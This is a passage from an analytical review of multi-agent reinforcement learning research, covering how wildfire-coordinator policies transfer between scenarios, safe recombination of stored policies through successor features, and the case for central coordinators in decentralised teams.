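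The Pyrenees coordinator lost much less from being moved than the Palisades coordinator did. In Palisades, it contained 7.6 percentage points more fires than random orders did, about three quarters of the 10.2-point gain from local training. In the Pyrenees, the Palisades coordinator gained only 0.7 points over random orders, compared with 10.0 points from local training.

The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees fire still performed somewhat worse in Palisades. The paper's text at one point calls this deficit statistically insignificant, but its table of tests gives p = 0.0012.

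These p-values account only for chance differences between fires. The researchers trained each coordinator once, so the tests show that this Palisades coordinator does badly in the Pyrenees, but not that every coordinator trained in Palisades would. One trained from different random starting weights might transfer better or worse.

### Training in both places

The researchers also trained a joint coordinator on both scenarios at once, with the same total of 150,000 fires, about 66,000 in Palisades and 84,000 in the Pyrenees. It scored 0.973 in Palisades and 0.018 in the Pyrenees. Neither score was significantly different from the local specialist's.

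In the invented warehouse example, the policy that did badly when the aisle was blocked earned an extra point when the aisle was clear. The Palisades coordinator's narrow training gave it no measurable advantage. Its score had levelled off after about 50,000 fires, so the other 100,000 added little, and the joint coordinator could use that practice on the Pyrenees.

Mixing the scenarios worked better than presenting them one after the other:

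| Training order | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.973 | 0.018 |
| 25,000 Palisades fires, then 125,000 Pyrenees fires | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| 75,000 Palisades fires, then 75,000 Pyrenees fires | 0.941 | −0.006 |

The researchers suggest that the coordinators trained in sequence partly forgot Palisades, and the scores fit this well. The Pyrenees coordinator scored 0.943 in Palisades without training there, so the 75,000 Palisades fires in the even split left no visible benefit.

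Forgetting can't explain the even split's poor score in the Pyrenees, though, because the Pyrenees fires came last. Lack of practice probably explains part of it, since the Pyrenees coordinator had kept improving until about 110,000 fires. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, may also have contributed. It fell steadily to zero over the 150,000 fires in this study, so if the sequential runs followed the same schedule, the Pyrenees phase of the even split began at half the original rate.

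No coordinator was trained on the third scenario, the Aegean island of Salamis. The joint coordinator scored 0.824 there and the Pyrenees coordinator 0.785, well ahead of the fixed rule (0.588) and random orders (0.420). The Palisades coordinator came last with 0.381, so an operator who had only that coordinator would have done better using the fixed rule.

The case for joint training is strong against Palisades training but weaker against Pyrenees training. In Salamis, the joint coordinator led the Pyrenees coordinator by only 0.039, with one training run for each. Across the two training scenarios combined, it led by 0.495 to 0.480 (p = 0.033), but almost all of that lead came from Palisades, where the Pyrenees coordinator had never trained.

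### Was Palisades too easy?

The researchers think the damage was so lopsided because the training scenarios differed in difficulty. In Palisades, even random orders contain most fires, so few episodes reward a better choice of tactics. In the Pyrenees, a coordinator has to learn good tactics to contain anything beyond the easiest fires, and those tactics also work in easier places.

 

Part of this explanation doesn't fit the containment figures. Local training raised containment by 10.2 points in Palisades and 10.0 in the Pyrenees, so good tactics changed the outcome of about as many fires in both places. The difference may lie in what a coordinator learns from those fires. The Palisades coordinator began to outperform random orders within its first 10,000 fires, which suggests that avoiding a few simple mistakes is enough to beat them there.

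A test in harsher weather gives another reason for doubt. The researchers made the air 5 °C hotter, lowered the humidity by 10 percentage points and increased the wind by 20%, without retraining anything. In Palisades, the score for random orders fell from 0.860 to 0.116, so the fires there became much harder than those in Salamis.

| Policy | Palisades, harsh weather | Salamis, normal weather |
|---|---|---|
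| Joint coordinator | 0.380 | 0.824 |
| Palisades coordinator | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Pyrenees coordinator | 0.326 | 0.785 |
| Fixed rule | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Random orders | 0.116 | 0.420 |

After training on easy fires, the Palisades coordinator still beat the fixed rule by 0.198 in harsh weather there, but it trailed the rule by 0.207 on the more moderate fires in Salamis. This suggests that the unfamiliar place hurt it more than the difficulty did. If it had learned tactics that only work on easy fires, it should have lost its advantage in the harsh weather.

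The difficulty of the training scenario may still explain why the Pyrenees coordinator transferred so well. But the two training scenarios also differ in terrain, vegetation, wind direction and the time before take-off, and two scenarios are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

The weather test also shows that the choice of test conditions affects how much policies differ in score. In mild weather in Palisades, every policy, including random orders, scored 0.995 or 0.996, so a test under those conditions would have shown no difference between them. In the Pyrenees, harsh weather overwhelmed the fleet whatever its orders, and the joint coordinator's lead over the fixed rule shrank from 0.106 to 0.039.

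All the coordinators lost about 0.6 in Palisades when the weather turned harsh. Nobody trained a coordinator in harsh weather, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss better tactics could have prevented, or how brittle the coordinators are.

Even the harsh weather was milder than conditions during the real Palisades fire of January 2025, on which the researchers based the scenario. The simulated wind normally blows at 2.6 to 5.4 metres per second, or about 6 to 12 miles per hour, with humidity between 22% and 90%. WeatherNation's *One Year Later* reports gusts of 40 to 60 miles per hour and humidity in single digits. According to Firehouse's *Timelines of Historic CA Wildfires Determined by UL Fire Safety Researchers*, dangerous winds also grounded aircraft, and no aerial tactics would have helped while they couldn't fly.

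### One ignition point

A coordinator could also be brittle within a single scenario. The researchers trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always started at the same point, in the centre of the usual zone. It scored 0.927 on fires that started there and −0.069 when the starting point varied.

Most of this drop again comes from harder fires. The ordinary Pyrenees coordinator, which hadn't specialised in fires from the central point, also did well on them but scored only 0.017 when the starting point varied. Narrow training lowered the score on these varied fires by 0.086, though the coordinator trained on one starting point kept more than a third of the ordinary coordinator's advantage over random orders.

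Though small, this is cleaner evidence of brittleness than the swap between Palisades and the Pyrenees, because the map, weather and fleet stayed the same. It also casts doubt on the group's previous study, *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2025), which trained a coordinator for two large air tankers on 3,000 Palisades fires with a fixed ignition point. The coordinator's mean score over the last 1,000 training fires was 0.911, against 0.755 for random tactics, and its results varied less. The group took this as a sign of stable performance under uncertainty, but didn't test the coordinator on fires that started anywhere else.

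### What the coordinator may have relied on

The coordinator receives 69 numbers at each step, three of which label the scenario. One of the three is 1 and the others are 0. During Palisades training, the Palisades input is always 1 and the Pyrenees input is always 0.

During training, a connection from an input that is always 0 has no effect on the network's output, so training leaves it at its random starting value. The Palisades input acts as a constant that the rest of the network comes to depend on. In the Pyrenees, that constant disappears and the untrained connections become active. Part of the Palisades coordinator's failure may therefore be an artefact of the label, unrelated to firefighting.

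The label is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Pyrenees coordinator went through the same swap in Palisades and still scored 0.943, and all three coordinators received an unfamiliar label in Salamis. But the effect of an unfamiliar label depends on the random starting values, so it could have hurt one coordinator and spared another. Running the Palisades coordinator in the Pyrenees with the Palisades label left on would be a simple check, but the study reports no such test.

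Other inputs also moved outside their training range. The wind direction stays within 45 degrees of 15 degrees in Palisades and within 30 degrees of 300 degrees in the Pyrenees, so the two ranges meet only at 330 degrees. The coordinator also receives the fire's coordinates but no map. In Palisades, it could learn to give certain orders for fires at certain coordinates, which would be useless or harmful on another map.

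A policy that receives information about its surroundings may still use it poorly. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones calculated a description of the surrounding obstacles from their laser scans. Drones that received this description only as an extra input transferred poorly to an unseen maze. They did better when they used it to choose between specialised parts of their network, though the test had only 20 episodes.

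The firefighting study also uses one central policy that sees the whole fire and fleet, and the aircraft always obey it, so the study does not test a decentralised team. This is in effect a single-agent problem, so the failure comes from the policy's reliance on whatever stayed constant in training, not from conventions between separately acting learners. The coordinator's orders are a form of explicit coordination, and the result limits the case for having a coordinator, because central orders can keep ten aircraft working to one plan even when that plan is wrong for the place.

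The researchers also kept the same stated goal, but the score weighs the four kinds of damage differently in each region because it divides each kind by its regional maximum. Those maximums are 300,000 deaths and about 131,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Palisades, and 10,000 deaths and about 2.4 million tonnes in the Pyrenees. One death therefore counts as much as 0.44 tonnes of emissions in Palisades and 236 tonnes in the Pyrenees. This probably had little effect on the results, since the penalty for an escaped fire outweighs all four kinds of damage, but a coordinator that had to choose between saving lives and saving forest would have learned very different priorities in the two regions.

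### Decentralised teams and unfamiliar opponents

Kim and colleagues studied the same kind of failure in teams without a coordinator. In their simulated battles, each unit acts on its own observations, and the opponent follows a script. The scripts differ in whether the enemy units shoot, whom they attack and how they move. These options and three possible starting distances between the sides give 189 combinations. The researchers trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of them and tested the teams on others, using five battle scenarios and eight training runs for each.

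Teams trained with MAPPO won less often when they trained on more combinations, contrary to what the firefighting results might suggest. With 3 training combinations, their win rate fell from 75.7% on familiar combinations to 66.5% on unseen ones. With 10, it fell from 53.7% to 19.7%, and with 30, from 53.5% to 17.2%.

Each training set had its own test set, so these figures don't show that variety is harmful. All the combinations in the smallest set used the same starting distance, while the larger sets varied it. The largest set included five opponents that never shoot, whereas all ten of its unseen opponents do. But even if the teams won every battle against those five, they would still have won about 44% of battles against the other familiar opponents, far above 17.2%. Some of the unseen opponents differed from a familiar one in a single setting, such as which unit they target.

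The next table gives win rates averaged over the three set sizes.

| Method | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| MAPPO that infers the current conditions | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| M3PPO (worst-case training) | 40.1% | 15.3% |
| LEICA | 78.2% | 59.5% |

M3PPO trains a team to handle the worst disturbances to its actions, and it did worse than ordinary training against both kinds of opponent. This fits the limits of worst-case training described earlier, since disturbing a team's actions is a poor way to simulate an enemy with a different strategy.

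Kim and colleagues' own method, LEICA, divides the variables that describe a battle into two groups. The first group contains those that the team's actions change immediately, such as its own positions and the enemy's health. The second contains those that depend mainly on the enemy's response, such as the enemy's positions. A learned model estimates how strongly each variable in the first group affects the enemy's next response. During training, an agent gets a small bonus when its action changes the influential variables more than its average action would. The bonus gradually shifts towards variables that matter for winning.

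The team therefore practises steering its opponent as well as recognising it. The bonus matters more than the recognition. In the tests with 10 training combinations, a version of LEICA won 56.5% of battles under unseen conditions. Without the bonus, but still inferring current conditions, it won 28.1%.

LEICA won 59.5% of the unseen battles overall, so at least 25 points of MAPPO's shortfall there were avoidable and can't be blamed on stronger opponents. But LEICA also won 17.2 points more often under familiar conditions, so much of its advantage comes from playing better in general. Its win rate still fell 18.7 points from familiar to unseen conditions, compared with 26.5 for MAPPO.

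Joint training on only two scenarios carried over to Salamis, while training on 30 combinations did little for the decentralised teams. The two studies' tasks are too different to credit the central coordinator for this. One important difference is how closely the agents must cooperate. The aircraft mostly fight the fire separately, each choosing its own targets, and one aircraft's water drop is useful whatever the others do.

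*Certifying cooperation* (2026) trained pairs of agents to reach the exits of small grid worlds containing a laser. In some layouts each agent could get out on its own, and in others the pair had to cooperate. When the agents could get out on their own, both escaped from new layouts 8.2% of the time after training on one layout and 70.2% of the time after training on 500.

On the cooperative layouts, the same variety produced almost no joint escapes. With 500 training layouts, both agents got out in only 0.1% of test episodes. The share of agents that escape hid this failure because it also counts episodes where only one agent gets out, which made up 86.7% of test episodes under MAPPO. The gap in that share between training and test layouts shrank from 0.505 to 0.021, mainly because the agents had become worse on the training layouts, so the small gap is not evidence of good generalisation.

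## Giving a trained team a new goal by recombining old policies

A city may want the same traffic signals to prioritize cars during the morning rush and pedestrians when schools let out. Retraining every signal for each new set of priorities takes a lot of computation. It takes less to train policies for a few goals in advance and combine them when a new goal arrives. For a single agent, the combined policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy. In a team, this guarantee can fail if each agent combines policies on its own.

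### Pricing an old policy under a new goal

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable quantities, called features, and that a new goal changes only the weights. A policy's successor features are the expected future totals of these features, with later amounts discounted. The policy's value under any goal is then the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight under that goal (a dot product).

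In this invented example, a traffic signal has two stored policies and two features, the number of cars and the number of pedestrians that get across.

| Stored policy | Cars | Pedestrians | Value in rush hour (weights 3, 1) | Value after school (weights 1, 2) | Value under a new goal (weights 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long greens | 50 | 10 | 160 | 70 | 60 |
| Frequent crossings | 30 | 40 | 130 | 110 | 70 |

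The stored totals give the value of both old policies under the new goal, without training a new policy or trying either old one on the street. The calculation works because the weights don't affect what each policy does. If the traffic changes, the totals are wrong and no choice of weights can correct them.

### Choosing again at every step

The operator could switch to "frequent crossings" for the new goal, but generalised policy improvement can do better because it chooses again at every step. For each action and stored policy, the controller has the successor features of taking that action now and following that policy afterwards. It multiplies these features by the new weights to get a value for each combination, then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy.

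Suppose pedestrians are waiting, and stopping the cars is worth 70 under "frequent crossings", more than any other option, so the controller stops them. A few minutes later, the crossing is empty and a queue of cars has formed. Keeping the light green is now worth 68 under "long greens", while the best option under "frequent crossings" is worth 63, so the light stays green. By using both policies, the controller can outperform either one alone.

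Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. This is because an agent can always keep following the best stored policy from its current state, and choosing again later can only help. If the stored values are off by up to ε, the resulting policy may fall short of the best stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 40ε when γ = 0.95.

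A second theorem bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best policy for the new goal. The bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the library has a policy. In a test with 250 navigation tasks, where the value of three kinds of objects kept changing, the method's return was more than twice that of an earlier technique for reusing policies.

Both theorems assume a single agent in an environment whose dynamics stay fixed. In a team, several agents make decisions at the same time, and each agent's teammates are part of its environment.

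### When every agent recombines separately

The most direct way to extend this rule to a team is for each agent to apply it to its own choices. *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement* (de Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan, 2024) did this with traffic signals that balance vehicle flow against pedestrian flow, and reported effective behaviour for any preference between the two. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) calls this approach independent composition and proves that the single-agent guarantee doesn't extend to it.

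Their counterexample has two agents and two steps. At each step, each agent chooses action 0 or action 1. If their first actions match, the team moves to state A, and if they differ, it moves to state B. Each agent's reward depends only on the current state and its own action. The new goal has weights 9 and 8, so an action with features (1, 3) earns 9 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 33. The full set of rewards is:

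| | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second step in A | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second step in B | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library holds two joint policies, which I'll call P and Q here only as labels.

P and Q both begin with action 0 for agent 1 and action 1 for agent 2, which leads to B. Under P, both agents then take action 0, and the team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. Under Q, agent 1 takes the poor action 1 in B, and the team earns 213.

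Each agent now works out its own best first action, assuming that its teammate will act as it does in the library:

- Agent 1 expects agent 2 to take action 1. Action 0 then leads to B and is worth 33 + 101 = 134, while action 1 leads to A and is worth 48 + 36 = 84. Agent 1 chooses action 0.
- Agent 2 expects agent 1 to take action 0. Action 0 then leads to A and is worth 56 + 119 = 175, while action 1 leads to B and is worth 94 + 59 = 153. Agent 2 also chooses action 0.

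Since the actions match, the team reaches A. There agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 0, for a total of 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268, which is 19 less than P. Agent 1 earns 93 instead of its stale value of 134, which was based on agent 2 still taking action 1.

Zhao and Li describe the result as worse than every policy in the library, but 268 is better than Q's 213. They prove only that the team can do worse than its best stored policy. Their description would be true if the library contained only P. The agents choose actions using only values from P, so removing Q would not change their actions, and they would still do worse than P.

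Stale values are also only part of the explanation. Agent 1's first action is the same as under P, so the change of course comes from agent 2 alone. This change raises agent 2's reward by 22 and lowers agent 1's by 41, which accounts for the loss of 19. Agent 1's loss has no effect on agent 2's choice, which is based only on agent 2's own reward. Giving agent 1 correct information about that choice would not have helped, because agent 1 would then have taken action 1, which would have raised its own reward from 93 to 149 but reduced the team's total to 264.

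If each agent had scored its options by the team's total reward, the pair would have reached the best possible result, 321. But this doesn't always work. For example, two waiting robots may each correctly calculate that entering a crossing helps the team if the other stays put, and then both enter.

Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out a similar gap in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, for a single learner joining unfamiliar teammates. The reward stays the same, but the new teammates change the dynamics, so the stored successor features no longer apply. They score actions by estimating the learner's own contribution to the team's reward. This should make the scores less sensitive to who the teammates are, but it does not restore any guarantee. According to Nigam's *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (2026), the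 method coordinates well when the library contains some relevant skills but can struggle when it contains none.

### Two conditions for safety, and switching together

Zhao and Li prove that independent composition is safe if two conditions hold. The first, alignment, is the IGM condition applied to the new goal, which requires the agents' separate best choices to form the best joint action. The second, validity, requires the stored values to stay correct after every agent has recombined its policies. Under both conditions, the agents choose the same joint action as a central controller that applies generalised policy improvement to the whole team, so the single-agent guarantee also applies to the team.

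The counterexample satisfies alignment, since every state has exactly one best joint action, but it violates validity. The proof requires a strong form of validity, in which the agents' separate scores add up to the team's true value. This always holds when no agent's actions affect another's movements or rewards, but such agents have little need to coordinate. Traffic signals do affect one another, because the cars that one intersection releases queue at the next.

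The safe alternative is synchronised composition. At each step, the team finds the stored joint policy with the highest value under the new goal, and every agent plays its part in that policy. The proof that this does at least as well as every stored policy works backwards from the end of the task. Suppose the claim holds when t steps remain. With t + 1 steps remaining, the team takes the next joint action of the best stored policy, so it reaches the same states as that policy would, and from there it does at least as well. The values stay valid because every agent's teammates are following the same stored policy.

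Synchronised composition earns 287 in the counterexample, but it can't give different agents different goals unless a stored joint policy already does so. For example, a library of city-wide policies can't make the signals on a main road favour cars while those near a school favour pedestrians. In Zhao and Li's grid-world test, where two agents had to collect rewards in separate regions, synchronised composition scored about 23 and independent composition about 38.

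The agents must also agree on which policy to follow. In Zhao and Li's model, every agent sees the full state, so they can all reach the same choice separately. Agents that see only their own surroundings would need messages or a coordinator.

A central controller that compares every joint action would reach 321 in the counterexample. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a network of 196 signals with two settings each has about 10⁵⁹ joint actions.

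### Learning how to combine policies

Zhao and Li's own method, MA-USFA, learns which stored policy each agent should follow. Its lower layer predicts each agent's successor features, and takes that agent's teammates' goals as an input so that the predictions don't assume one fixed set of teammates. Its upper layer, the composer, uses the state, the goals and the predicted values to select a stored policy for each agent.

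The researchers first train the lower layer, then freeze it. The composer starts out making the same choices as independent composition and learns to correct them where they lower the team's reward. All of this training happens before deployment, over the range of goals that the designers expect. The system needs no further training when a new goal arrives.

The grid-world test used a 5 × 5 grid and deducted 2 points whenever a collision blocked an agent. The researchers varied the chance that two agents heading for the same cell would collide. The table gives the return over 40 steps for a team of two agents. The last column is for policies trained from scratch on each goal.

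| Regions and collision chance | Synchronised | Independent | MA-USFA | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 0% | 23.42 | 38.73 | 38.40 | 38.69 |
| Separate, 100% | 23.44 | 38.31 | 38.25 | 38.48 |
| Shared, 0% | 31.52 | 38.77 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| Shared, 50% | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| Shared, 100% | 31.24 | 7.07 | 31.18 | 30.33 |
| Average of all eight settings | 28.35 | 28.22 | 34.70 | 34.46 |

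MA-USFA roughly matched retraining and had a much higher average than either fixed rule. With two agents, its advantage comes from behaving like the right fixed rule in each setting. An operator who always picked the better of the two rules would average 34.88. MA-USFA was slightly worse than synchronised composition when collisions were likely. Another table lists its score for shared regions at a 50% collision chance as only 28.34, and the paper does not explain the difference.

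The results with five agents are stronger evidence for the composer. In shared regions with certain collisions, MA-USFA scored 66.34 and retraining 66.11, while synchronised composition scored 47.29 and independent composition −37.00. Every fixed rule scored far lower than MA-USFA, perhaps because a library of eight joint policies covers few of the ways five agents can divide the work.

The grid world is weaker evidence about stale values than it appears, because the stored values leave out the collision penalty by design, so neither fixed rule could take it into account. If the reported collision rate of 0.369 is the share of steps on which an agent was blocked, the penalty reduced independent composition's score by about 0.369 × 40 × 2 = 29.5 points, which is nearly all of its fall from 38.77 to 7.07.

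Synchronised composition also collapsed, to 7.08, when the researchers added a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested area. Because the stored values left out the penalty, that policy looked like the best in the library, even though another was worth 31.24. The safety guarantee therefore depends on stored values that cover everything in the reward, although Zhao and Li call synchronised composition "unconditionally safe".

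### A city's traffic signals

The larger test simulated 196 traffic signals on a 28 × 7 grid of Manhattan intersections. The features were queue length, waiting time, speed and pressure (a measure of congestion). In one task all the signals shared feature weights, and in the other each signal had its own.

| Goals | Method | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1,993 | 356 | 11.95 |
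| Shared | Independent | 2,009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | MA-USFA | 2,165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different | Synchronised | 1,527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different | Independent | 1,515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different | MA-USFA | 1,650 | 483 | 5.48 |

With shared goals, MA-USFA completed 41% more trips than the better fixed rule. Its average travel time was longer, at 288 seconds compared with 275 for independent composition. Zhao and Li attribute this to long trips that the fixed rules never completed and that therefore didn't count in the rules' averages.

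The two fixed rules performed almost equally. Independent composition was slightly ahead when all signals had the same goal, and synchronised composition was slightly ahead when they had different goals, which is the reverse of what the theory might suggest. Zhao and Li don't claim that these differences are meaningful. Synchronised composition also did slightly worse with five stored policies (1,993) than with one (2,032), although with exact values it should never do worse than any policy in its library.

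The city test had no retrained policies for comparison, so only the grid world supports the claim that MA-USFA performs as well as retraining. The composer also had 200 episodes of practice in the simulated city, and the fixed rules could not learn from practice. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning to control traffic better in general. A useful comparison would give the same extra training to a single policy that takes the goal weights as input.

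Each signal's composer also uses information from neighbouring intersections while it runs, so the gains come partly from explicit coordination. A real city would need working links between its signals to get them.

### Which new goals the method can handle

A weighted sum of known features can't express every goal. A signal system trained on queues, waiting times, pressure and speed has no stored total for ambulance delays, so no choice of weights will get it to clear a path for an ambulance. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward fits the formula if it is one of the features, but the designer has to think of it before training. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are possible for goals outside the weighted sums, though these guarantees are for a single agent.

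MA-USFA also depends on the designers anticipating the range of goals. In the city task with different goals, each weight varied between half and one and a half times its default value, so no weight changed sign, and the relative importance of two features changed from the default by a factor of three at most. These results don't show how the composer would handle a goal far outside that range.

The assumption of fixed dynamics may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. A city's traffic changes between rush hour and night, along with its priorities. Successor features that describe a policy's effects in rush hour could be badly wrong at night unless training covered both. A closed road would cause the same problem even if the goal didn't change.

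### Goals that appear and disappear

Sometimes the number of goals changes instead of their weights. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) study a robot that brings food to cats in a shelter. Requests appear at any time and expire if the robot takes too long. The robot has a separate copy of one trained policy for each request. Every few steps, each copy submits a bid along with its proposed action, and the highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. When a request appears or disappears, the system only has to add or remove a copy.

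Bids are penalized, because otherwise every copy would learn to bid the maximum. In the "Winner-Pays" version only the winner is penalized, and in the "All-Pay" version every bidder is. Shabadi and Mallik define a policy's control gain as how much better off it is if it wins the next interval than if it loses. They prove that under Winner-Pays, the policy with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, if its lead is large enough and the bid limit is high enough. Under All-Pay, bids are random in equilibrium. If the largest gain is G₁ and the second largest is G₂, the policy with gain G₁ wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), so a policy with twice the gain of its nearest rival wins 75% of the time.

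The score in the test was the number of requests served minus the number that expired. All-Pay scored 72.5 and Winner-Pays 49.4. A single policy handling all the requests scored between −51.6 and −14.2, depending on the extra rewards used in its training. Part of this difference may come from those extra rewards. Each bidding policy could earn a reward for approaching its own cat, but the single policy had no fixed target, so the researchers had to pick one for it by a rule such as "the nearest cat". After training with eight cats, the auction still worked well with up to 14.

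The auction only decides which goal a single robot pursues next, so it avoids the problem of several agents changing their behaviour at once rather than solving it. It can also be short-sighted because each bid reflects only one request. The most urgent request may win even if the robot could serve several others in the same time. All the goals must be of the same kind, so the method can add another cat but not a new type of task.

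### When the conditions change as well

Robots on Mars or under the sea may face new goals and new conditions together, with little human help. In *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment*, Santos and Tumer (2026) distinguish changes in goals from changes in conditions. They start from a Pareto set, a collection of policies where doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. The team can choose a different policy from this set if only its priorities change. But if conditions change, the set may be out of date, and a policy that was previously inferior may become one of the best.

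The paper's example is the Mars rover Spirit. After the motor of its front right wheel failed, operators drove it backwards. The locked, dragging wheel dug a trench that exposed silica deposits, which may be a sign of once-habitable conditions. The damage made the rover worse at covering ground but better at one kind of discovery. Measuring only the drop in distance travelled would not have shown that this trade-off had changed.

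Santos and Tumer propose that robot teams use world models, which are learned simulators of their surroundings. The robots would pool their observations, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and update the model when the two differ. They could then test their stored policies in the updated model without risking the hardware.

In principle, an updated model could address both weaknesses of stored successor features. It could recalculate a policy's effects after the dynamics change and test a new combination of policies with all the agents changing at once. In Zhao and Li's counterexample, even a simple simulation would have shown that the agents' separate choices earn 268, not 287. But the robots would need to share enough information to build an accurate model of the whole team, which is difficult when communication is slow or unreliable.

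The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and Santos and Tumer acknowledge that world models are not yet reliable enough for this use. They say researchers should turn to other approaches if the models' predictions consistently fail to match real performance after a change, or if policies trained on random faults do equally well with similar amounts of data and computing power.

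## Reassigning roles during a task and the argument for a coordinator

Suppose each of the six warehouse robots serves its own packing station, and halfway through the shift two stations close while orders pile up at a third. Some robots now need new roles, but each one sees only a few metres around itself and can't tell which stations have closed or where the others are going. The warehouse's monitoring system has this information, but a team built on centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) can use such information only during training.

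Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a team with no communication channel during execution can't realign itself when the right division of work depends on something none of its members can see. They call this the recoverability gap. More training doesn't help, because it only improves how agents use the information they have.

Suppose four agents are each randomly assigned a different one of four lanes, and nothing they observe depends on the assignment. Whatever rule an agent follows, it is in its correct lane a quarter of the time, so on average one of the four is in the right place. A larger network or more data doesn't change that average, but a message from a coordinator telling each agent its lane raises it to four. It is harder to determine how often real tasks hide the assignment this completely.

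### A coordinator that acts every k steps

Centralised training with mixed execution (CTME), the paper's proposal, adds a coordinator to the Dec-POMDP. The coordinator sees the state of the whole team, possibly late or only in summary, and sends each agent a signal that stands for a role, a sub-goal or a skill. Each agent then chooses its own actions from its local observations and its latest signal. The coordinator sends new signals every k steps, where k is the update period. If a step lasts one second and k is 60, the coordinator revises the robots' roles once a minute and the robots steer themselves in between.

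If k, the number of steps between the coordinator's signals, is longer than the task, the agents get only one assignment, at the start. Without that assignment, the method is ordinary centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). With k = 1, the coordinator sends signals at every step, but the agents still choose their own movements, so the coordinator doesn't have to compare every joint action the way a fully central controller would.

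Lee and colleagues suggest training such a team in two stages. The agents first learn a distinct behaviour for each signal. The designer then freezes the agents and trains the coordinator to pick signals that raise the team's reward. Zhao and Li trained their traffic-signal composer in much the same order.

Industry already runs many systems of this kind. Lee and colleagues give the example of VDA 5050, a standard interface for robot fleets. Under this standard, a central system collects status reports and assigns jobs and routes, while the robots work out their own positions and steer themselves. Lee and colleagues are therefore mainly criticizing research practice. The Dec-POMDP excludes a central channel by definition, and the standard benchmarks have fixed goals and short episodes, so a team's roles rarely go out of date.

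### The lane game

The paper illustrates the problem with a small game in which N agents simultaneously choose one of N lanes each. Each agent alone in its lane adds 1 point to the team's score, and each agent that shares a lane subtracts c points. The team gets the maximum score, N, whenever all the agents choose different lanes.

The agents are identical and see the same thing, so they all follow the same rule. If the rule names a particular lane, they all collide. They do better by choosing at random, with probability 1/N for each lane. An agent then has its lane to itself if the other N − 1 agents all choose other lanes, which happens with probability

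q = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

The agent contributes 1 with probability q and −c otherwise, so the team's expected reward is

W = N [q − c(1 − q)].

With four agents, q = (3/4)³ = 27/64, or about 0.422. If c = 1, then W = 4 × (0.422 − 0.578) = −0.625, whereas the optimum is 4. The next table gives the result for other team sizes, also with c = 1.

| Agents | Chance of being alone | Expected reward | Optimum |
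|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 42.2% | −0.625 | 4 |
| 10 | 38.7% | −2.25 | 10 |
| 100 | 37.0% | −26.1 | 100 |

As N grows, q approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, so about 63% of the agents in a large team collide. The expected reward is then negative whenever c is above about 0.58.

No other shared rule does better in a single round. The reward depends only on how many agents are alone in a lane. If every agent picks a given lane with probability p, that lane holds exactly one agent with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), which is highest at p = 1/N. The learning algorithm therefore does not cause the poor result.

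### Correlated equilibrium

Lee and colleagues use an idea from game theory to describe the value of a coordinator. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which two radios share one channel. A radio that transmits alone earns 1, a silent radio earns 0, and if both transmit, each loses c. In one equilibrium the first radio always transmits, and in another the second always does. These equilibria are efficient but unfair. In a third, both radios choose at random whether to transmit, which is fair, but each earns 0 on average.

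A correlated equilibrium adds a device that draws a joint action at random and privately sends each player its own part. It is an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring its instruction. Here the device can toss a fair coin to choose which radio transmits and which stays silent. The chosen radio has a free channel, and the other would cause a collision if it transmitted, so neither gains by deviating. Each earns 1/2 on average, and the radios never collide.

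In the lane game, the coordinator draws an assignment that gives each agent a different lane, and tells each agent only its own lane. With four agents there are 24 such assignments, and the team earns the full 4 points under any of them. An agent that ignored its instruction would enter an occupied lane. With c = 1, the team's reward would then fall from 4 to 0, because the two agents in the same lane would lose a point each and the other two would earn one each.

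The comparison with Nash equilibrium overstates the need for a coordinator. In a team that shares one reward, the best joint strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can improve on the best possible result. A fixed assignment, in which agent 1 takes lane 1, agent 2 takes lane 2, and so on, also earns 4 points without any signal. Random choice falls 4.625 points short of the optimum because every agent has to follow the same rule.

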